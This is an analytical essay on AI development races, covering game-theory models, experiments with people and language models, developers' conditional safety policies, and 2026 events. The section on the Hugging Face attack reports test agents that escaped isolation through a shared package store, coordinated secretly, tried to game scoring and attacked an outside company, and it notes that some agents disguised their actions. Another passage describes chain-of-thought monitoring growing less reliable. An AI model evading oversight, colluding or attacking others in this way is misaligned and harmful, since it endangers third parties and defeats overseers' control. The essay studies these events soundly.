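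In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all valuable work. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which harms both states. *C* is the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

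The table gives the thresholds that their formulas imply for two evenly matched states. A winner's advantage of 1 means the loser gets nothing. "Uncertainty" describes how weakly the outcome depends on being ahead.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | A state pauses if its rival does when *C* is above | A state pauses even if its rival races when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
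| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

This is the same pattern as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When the cost *C* is low, both states race. When it is high, both pause, and in between, each does what it expects the other to do. If the states are unequal, the stronger one can pause while the weaker one races, because the weaker state has more to gain from cutting corners. This happens when the stronger state has an 88% chance of winning and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

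A moratorium is possible in Roussel and colleagues' model because the harm from losing control can exceed the value of winning. That assumption seems reasonable if losing control could mean extinction, but an influential 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not allow it. Tan describes a similar result from Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation. In their model, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

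The moratorium also benefits from a less visible assumption that if both states pause, one of them still wins superintelligence safely and neither loses anything from the delay. A real moratorium would postpone cures and economic growth, perhaps for decades, and governments would count that against it.

Roussel and colleagues also say that states are coming to see the danger as greater, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This is decent evidence that concern has spread. It doesn't show that any government puts the cost of losing control above the value of winning. (Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

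*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn published through the US National Bureau of Economic Research in May 2026, is more pessimistic. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, developers sacrifice safety to finish first, in a game where each decides only once. This removes the main support for pacing, because a developer can't start slowly, watch its rival and respond. The assumption of a single decision suits an irreversible choice, such as releasing a model's trained parameters, but it suits the speed of development less well, since a company can change that from month to month.

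### What people and language models do in such games

All these models assume that players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people actually do by recruiting participants online and pairing them as rival companies. The game was completed by 340 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also immediately paid 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe paid 1 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds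 in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. Players were no safer at 90% than at 60%, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that they would be. The researchers also measured each player's taste for risk beforehand with a choice of gambles, but it did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

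The 10% group looks more reckless, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other traits. The 10% group took part later than the others, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The rival's previous move mattered much more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high after the rival had done so. The experiment can't show whether players thought they were in an assurance game and matched what they expected from the other side, or were punishing bad behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because both would produce this pattern.

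The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, but this association was only just significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated association was reversed for that player. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data, not by testing a prediction.

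The prize may explain why so many people took risks even at 90%. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the full 100 units, with only a 10% chance of a setback. Making that one choice earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and tying. In the real race, a slightly better model doesn't win the whole market, so one small risk should be less tempting. But in the game a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

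In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game. Each of seven models played against copies of itself, producing 60 records per model to compare with 340 from people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
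| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Claude Opus 5 and people behaved very differently in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. People varied much more from one another, with some very cautious and others reckless at every level of risk.

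A sentence in the instructions could affect a model's choices more than all of this. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very tolerant of risk instead of very averse to it, Unsafe choices rose by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies ever let AI systems decide how fast to develop AI, the owner's instructions may matter more than the model's analysis of the game.

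The models may not have understood the game, either. Pham and colleagues ran a full comprehension test only on a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22.2% of the time. Showing it the arithmetic raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52.0% to 60.8%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Most of the seven models in the main comparison were small and cheap too. The results are a reason not to use language models in place of people in such studies, and they are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

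### Where real races differ from the models

Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms, but at least five developers had very large amounts of compute at the end of 2025. Suppose that one developer racing is enough to remove the benefit of pacing for the others. If each of a developer's four rivals will pace with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.8^4, or 41%. In the assurance game above, pacing was worthwhile only if this chance was over 50%, so the developer should race, even though each rival will probably pace. For pacing to be worthwhile, each rival's probability of pacing would have to be above about 84%.

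But a pacing agreement doesn't have to include everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind races to catch up even when pacing is the stable outcome, and it adds no risk until it reaches the front. Only developers that could pass the safety level have to hold back. The leaders lose their lead as followers catch up, and the number of developers that must cooperate grows. In small tests with three to five players, Pham and colleagues found no steady trend in Unsafe choices as the group grew, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the tests can't isolate the effect of group size.

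The assumption that a disaster ends both firms' profits strongly favours restraint. An AI system could do great harm to the public and leave its developer in business. If only one disaster in three ended the firms' profits, a hazard of 0.9 to the world would be a hazard of 0.3 to them. That is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so they would race, even though the danger to the public would be unchanged. A government could encourage restraint by making it credible that a serious accident at one developer would shut down the whole industry. Every developer would then have a financial stake in its rivals' safety as well as its own.

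The firms in this game also agree on how large the risk is, but real developers don't. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.9. The first prefers to race even if its rival paces. The second would like both to pace, but it knows the first will race, so its better choice is to race too. Even researchers disagree about the risk. In survey results that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so roughly half put it lower.

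Developers may also disagree about who is safer. In Tan's example, one country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. Letting the rival go first then adds 5% × 200 = 10 to the country's expected losses, which equals the cost of deploying. It would want to deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. This reason becomes stronger the worse the country thinks the disaster would be, and both sides can believe that they are the safer one. Tan attributes versions of the argument to the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

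## What racing does to safety work

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety work advances at the same speed however fast the firms race. A real race could slow safety work down or, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues, speed it up.

### Four routes from competition to risk

Competition could make AI more dangerous in four ways. Developers might test each model for less time, move people and chips from safety to capabilities, withhold information that others need, or build models faster than anyone can learn how to check them.

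In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This is the best-known evidence about testing time, but it is testimony that journalists passed on, not a measurement. The length of a review is also only a rough guide to its quality, because OpenAI uses automated tests, which can do more in a day than people can.

Safety testing can get worse without anyone deciding to cut it. Until October 2024, Anthropic's safety policy called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of model improvements. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this schedule pushed teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of thoroughness and better methods. Anthropic extended the interval to six months. A developer that improves its models more often has the same problem, even if its testers work as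 hard as before.

Readers can learn little from public dates about how long developers test their models. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its own scale (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, on September 3. The dates alone don't show that OpenAI hurried, because it had started testing before August 7 and may have used the four weeks well.

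Evidence on staff and chips is thinner still. Denain and Wu's breakdown of OpenAI's research compute separates final training runs from other research, but not safety from capabilities. That line would be hard to draw anyway. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, points out that training on human feedback, a central method for making models behave, was also key to making the first AI assistants useful. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

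OpenAI has published the cost of one safety measure. In August 2026 it began monitoring far more of what its models do during training and tests, and it estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it watches. With a fixed number of chips, a developer that monitors everything can therefore run 1/1.2, or 83%, as much as one that monitors nothing. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so it would make up the difference in

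log(1.2) / log(4) ≈ 0.13 years,

or about seven weeks. That is an upper limit, since much of a developer's compute needs no such monitoring. Seven weeks is cheap for a company that thinks years ahead, but it matters to one that expects a rival's release next month.

Secrecy is better documented. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The redactions are less worrying than a footnote in which the investigators admit that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again,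 and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs, according to The Decoder. A developer would have to show outsiders how it trains its models, which is what it least wants rivals to learn. Anthropic has also become more guarded with its own staff. It used to promise its unredacted risk reports to all regular staff, but since July 2026 it has promised them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get lightly redacted versions. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and to the sensitivity of some information, and theft is a real danger, so competition is at most part of the reason.

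Some secrecy helps safety. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from customers, and Pachocki says this was mainly to avoid pressure to train that reasoning to look good. A secondary reason was to keep rivals from copying it through distillation.

Methods for checking models can also fail as the models become more capable, even if nobody cuts corners. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki reports that this is getting less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. Pachocki gives no figures, but METR found that in about 7% of the records it evaluated from the July incident, agents had disguised some of what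 they did, though only on a small scale. METR's staff had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

A monopolist that scaled up quickly could have the same problem. Competition makes it worse because a developer that waits for better methods may lose customers and its lead.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for handling dangerous models, and both sets of rules take account of what rivals do.

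When OpenAI introduced version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

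There is a sensible argument for the clause: OpenAI protects few people by withholding dangerous help that anyone can already get from a rival's model. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and one careless company can lower the standard at a more careful one. If every developer had such a clause, standards would fall across the industry even if each developer stayed a little stricter than the worst.

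OpenAI still called the framework its foundation in May 2026, but said in August that it would revise the framework. In Astra's case, the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

Anthropic made a larger change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's earlier policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, split the policy into things Anthropic will do regardless and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table summarises what Anthropic promises in the current version, 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive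 cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or is about to have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | to match or exceed those measures, and delay until it does |
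| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless | no specific delay, though it "would strongly consider" pausing |

The last row covers the case that Anthropic's three scenarios leave out, which is the most dangerous kind of race.

Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had recently expressed similar concerns, but he was giving an opinion about the industry, which doesn't establish that his company's own safety framework has such a clause.

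The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word by withdrawing its promise to pause. Some of them conclude that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. A promise to pause matters most when keeping it requires sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to make any. Anthropic says the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

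A conditional promise can still be useful. In the assurance game, each side does best by slowing down if the other does, and the second row of the table commits Anthropic to something close to that. But if every developer promises to be careful only once the others are, all of them can keep their promises and go on racing. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If it justifies going ahead by citing the risks that rivals pose anyway, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve, so executives at least can't use that excuse on their own.

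### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased one. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

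OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found that they could leave messages in a store of software packages they all used. METR found that about 1,200 agents used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to learn something useful to the group. On July 11 they began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 agents took part. They seemed mainly to want details of how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the codes, but they believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

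OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them case by case. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. OpenAI wouldn't tell Reuters when the slowdown had begun, and the reason for it is also unclear. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also pointed to Astra's cyber capabilities. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

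The pause slowed some projects much more than others. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its frontier research. But other models took up most of the chips Astra had been using, and experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August (Fortune, 2026). Astra came out less than eight weeks after the attack.

Later in September OpenAI paused training again, after its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on October 1. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, but Condon's start date would make it only about six.

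OpenAI's rivals kept going when it paused. Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. On November 30 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

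In September, five state lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws warned of a catastrophe from the developers' "rush" to build capable systems before solving safety (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). OpenAI's account of the attack gives their warning some support, though it doesn't prove that racing was to blame. OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools. Its new system, which it built within weeks once it had a reason to, covers all tests with tools on models as capable as Sol or better, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something. In July, more than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, so an alert that quick might have stopped them well before the attack.

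That still doesn't show that competition kept OpenAI from building it earlier. The company may not have expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves. The agents were taking a test of dangerous capabilities, which is safety work of a kind, and nobody had rushed them into a product. Anthropic and Meta disclosed attacks by their own models around the same time, which could mean that all three companies were hurrying or just that they build similar systems. Telling which would require internal records, such as a decision to delay a safeguard to meet a deadline. METR's study covered what the agents did and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

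The aftermath of the attack is better evidence about racing than the attack itself. OpenAI stopped valuable training while its rivals continued, so a pause was possible despite competition. But the pause was short and covered only part of the company's work.

### What insiders said in autumn 2026

On September 6, three days after the release of Astra, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making AI systems behave as intended. He wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety standards. His warning is more credible because he runs the research he is worried about and his employer, OpenAI, profits from it. But he also wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement, which he saw as the only way to stay at the frontier.

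Two days later Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also said he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His estimate is a personal judgement about AI as a whole, and he didn't say how much of the risk comes from racing.

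By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The two pauses support its claim about slowing down, but outsiders can't easily check whether its culture is broken.

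This evidence is all testimony, but it comes from people at several levels of two rival companies, and much of it goes against their financial interests. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also signed a petition acknowledging that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". New York assemblymember Alex Bores is more skeptical of the companies' own warnings. He points out that technology firms have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite, and he accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

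On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Whether this is good advice depends on what happens after someone leaves. A company that loses respected researchers over safety may change to keep the rest, or it may replace them with people who care less about safety, leaving nobody inside to object. Coxon's departure drew attention, but Hubinger can still direct alignment research because he stayed.

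### The case for competing on safety

Amodei thinks that competition can improve safety, and calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes this from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes its safety methods, which others can adopt. It also shows that a careful company can succeed, which puts pressure on the rest to be careful too. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Bengio's advice also works only if developers care why researchers come and go.

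Amodei sees a similar effect sometimes with customers. A bank won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores instructions, so a developer can earn money by making agents more obedient. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with this argument, though it is OpenAI's own assessment. Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose on news of its six-week delay, less than two weeks after it went public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

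But customers can only reward what they can see. Pachocki distinguishes between a model pursuing the goal it has been given and a model keeping to good values in situations nobody trained it for. Customers quickly notice whether a model pursues its goal, but they may not see a failure of values until it is serious. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test inside OpenAI, where no customer could have noticed anything.

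Another argument for staying at the frontier is that safety researchers need the best models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei compares early work on alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2023 couldn't deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so researchers could learn little from them about deception. Pachocki adds that only advances in reasoning models made it possible to read a model's reasoning. He also thinks defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems from other AI, and calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

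The argument that safety research needs more capable models now partly supports slowing down. Amodei describes current models as a gold mine for alignment research and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, researchers need time to study these models more than they need new ones. The defensive argument is stronger, because defenders need models at least about as good as the attackers'. But it is a reason not to fall behind, and it weakens if everyone slows down together.

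In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He also likes the recruiting effect, though he suspects that some recruits give whatever reasons they think Anthropic wants to hear. But he objects that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top on safety, and so draws others into both races. He believes that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, and if they are, the race to the top doesn't justify drawing others into the race to superintelligence.

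Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's presence speeds up capabilities or safety, but example speeds from Fudenberg and Koh's model illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose capabilities advance at a speed of 1 and safety at 0.5, so the gap between them grows by 0.5 in each unit of time. If Anthropic's presence speeds up capabilities across the industry by 10%, to 1.1, it must also speed up safety by 20%, to 0.6, to keep the gap from growing faster. The slower safety advances relative to capabilities, the larger the percentage by which Anthropic must speed it up to offset the same speedup in capabilities.

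Amodei admits that leading gives Anthropic more influence over others but also accelerates the field. He says a company can also drive the race to the top from behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to insist on being first. Anthropic would find it hard to drop back on purpose because it needs fast-growing revenue to pay for the compute it has reserved.

Mowshowitz and Amodei differ most over how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic looks great if careful engineering and good intentions are enough, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they aren't. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. If he is right, having a careful leader that others copy justifies some extra speed. But if safety requires discoveries that nobody knows how to schedule,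 raising the industry's standards helps much less than having more time.

OpenAI's August pause may be a small example of the race to the top, with Anthropic following. Anthropic at first argued that its guardrails made such a pause unnecessary, but by the end of November it was delaying its own training to meet what Amodei called "a higher standard of safety". OpenAI's example may have influenced that decision, but so may Coxon's resignation and months of public alarm.

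## How not knowing a rival's progress affects restraint

Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend on facts about its competitors that it often won't be able to check, and other developers have the same problem. They can test the models their rivals release, but they can't see the ones their rivals are still training or using only in-house. An unknown rival is a competitor whose progress, intentions or existence the others can't observe. The leading developers know that the others exist, so they are mainly uncertain about one another's progress.

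People disagree about whether not knowing a rival's progress makes a race worse. A developer that can't see how far its rivals have got may fear the worst and hurry, but one that can see may hurry because they are close behind. The usual example of fear driving a race is the atomic bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But the paper adds that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war. Learning that a rival is behind may therefore prevent a race but not be enough to stop one that has already started.

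### Why knowing the score can be dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued that teams racing to build the first AI are safer when they know less about one another. In their model, each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

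Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

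*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to undercut it, which is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, it chooses 0.5. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to draw level, and winning at that level is worth 0.3 to it, the same as losing to the leader (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.6, which is worth more to it than the 0.48 it would get by losing. A team can therefore be more careful when its lead is large, while two teams that know they are level take no precautions.

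Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two kinds of ignorance. A team that knows only its own capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*) when it has one rival. If teams don't even know their own capability, each chooses *μ*/(2*e*), where a high *μ* means that ability matters more than cutting corners. Both levels are again capped at 1. The table gives the probability of disaster that these formulas imply for two teams.

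| Enmity | Maximum capability *μ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In most rows, disaster is more likely when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too, which is rare when *μ* is high. If both teams can see each other's capability, two strong teams also take big risks whenever they are close in capability.

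The fourth row is an exception. When enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters a lot, the teams are safer if they can see each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues discuss this exception in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they say without qualification that more information means more danger.

The column in which teams know nothing no longer describes AI, so it is a weak argument for ignorance. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it came close, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now use scaling laws to predict much of what their next training run will achieve.

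### When openness makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck and get a different answer. In their version, two states race to build a dangerous technology, and a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 60% of the time when *m* is 2, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

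Luck makes close races safer because it reduces what a state gains by cutting corners. If two states know they are exactly level, the equations give each a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*), capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the states take full precautions when *m* is 2. Their safety level falls to 0.37 when *m* is 6 and to 0.11 when it is 20.

Openness also restrains weak states. A weak state that can't see its rival's progress may cut corners in the hope of winning, and with luck it sometimes does. If it knows it is far behind, it has less reason to try. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) similarly finds that a follower with little capability doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

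So openness encourages restraint when states are far apart and discourages it when they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, the first effect is stronger when *m* is below 6 and the second when *m* is above 6. Even above 6, secrecy may not help much. At the extreme where luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a disaster risk of about 49.5% in this example whether or not the states can see each other's progress.

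Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases from the Cold War and after:

| | Rivals far apart | Rivals close |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress hidden** | Missile race: the United States wrongly thought it was far behind and built quickly | South Africa: it secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race |
| **Progress public** | Non-proliferation treaty: states far behind, such as Argentina and Brazil, chose not to race | Space race: after Sputnik, the United States hurried and launched a satellite within four months |

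The missile race is the best example of harm from secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles to their own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Learning the truth four years earlier might have prevented part of this buildup, but the Americans kept building long after they knew they were ahead.

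Emery-Xu and colleagues picked the four cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. Some also have other explanations. States that signed the non-proliferation treaty got help with peaceful nuclear technology and would have risked strong international retaliation by building a bomb, whatever they knew about their rivals' lead.

It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the field is well established or success is near. The predictability of scaling suggests that AI is closer to that case. But several developers earn large revenues at once, and a new method can change who leads. News of a narrow lead is probably most dangerous when developers believe that AI is about to automate AI research, because they may then expect a small lead to grow by itself.

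They also find that if the losing side runs risky tests too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. This is worrying for AI because every frontier developer runs its own powerful models, whether or not it is ahead.

### How long a developer can race unseen

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are level take no precautions. But in Fudenberg and Koh's game of racing and pacing, firms find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams decide only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond as soon as a rival speeds up.

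A developer's ability to respond when a rival races protects it less if the response comes late. The monitoring lag is the time it takes rivals to learn of a developer's internal progress. In an extension of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag *L* before it becomes public and starts to earn money. A firm that secretly races gains capability at speed 1 while its rival paces at speed *g*, so it is ahead by *L*(1 − *g*) when the rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it cannot close the gap.

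With the numbers used earlier (*α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9), pacing forever is worth 0.4. Secretly breaking away is worth

*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*) / 2.9

The part divided by 2.4 is the firm's profit while its rival still paces, and the part divided by 2.9 is its profit once both race. With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345. As the lag *L* grows, that value rises towards 0.417, passing 0.4 when *L* is about 0.61. If the lag is longer than that, each firm does better by cheating, and pacing collapses. A firm that cheats for 0.61 units of time gains a lead of about 0.30, which makes its profit at that moment 84% higher than if it had kept pacing.

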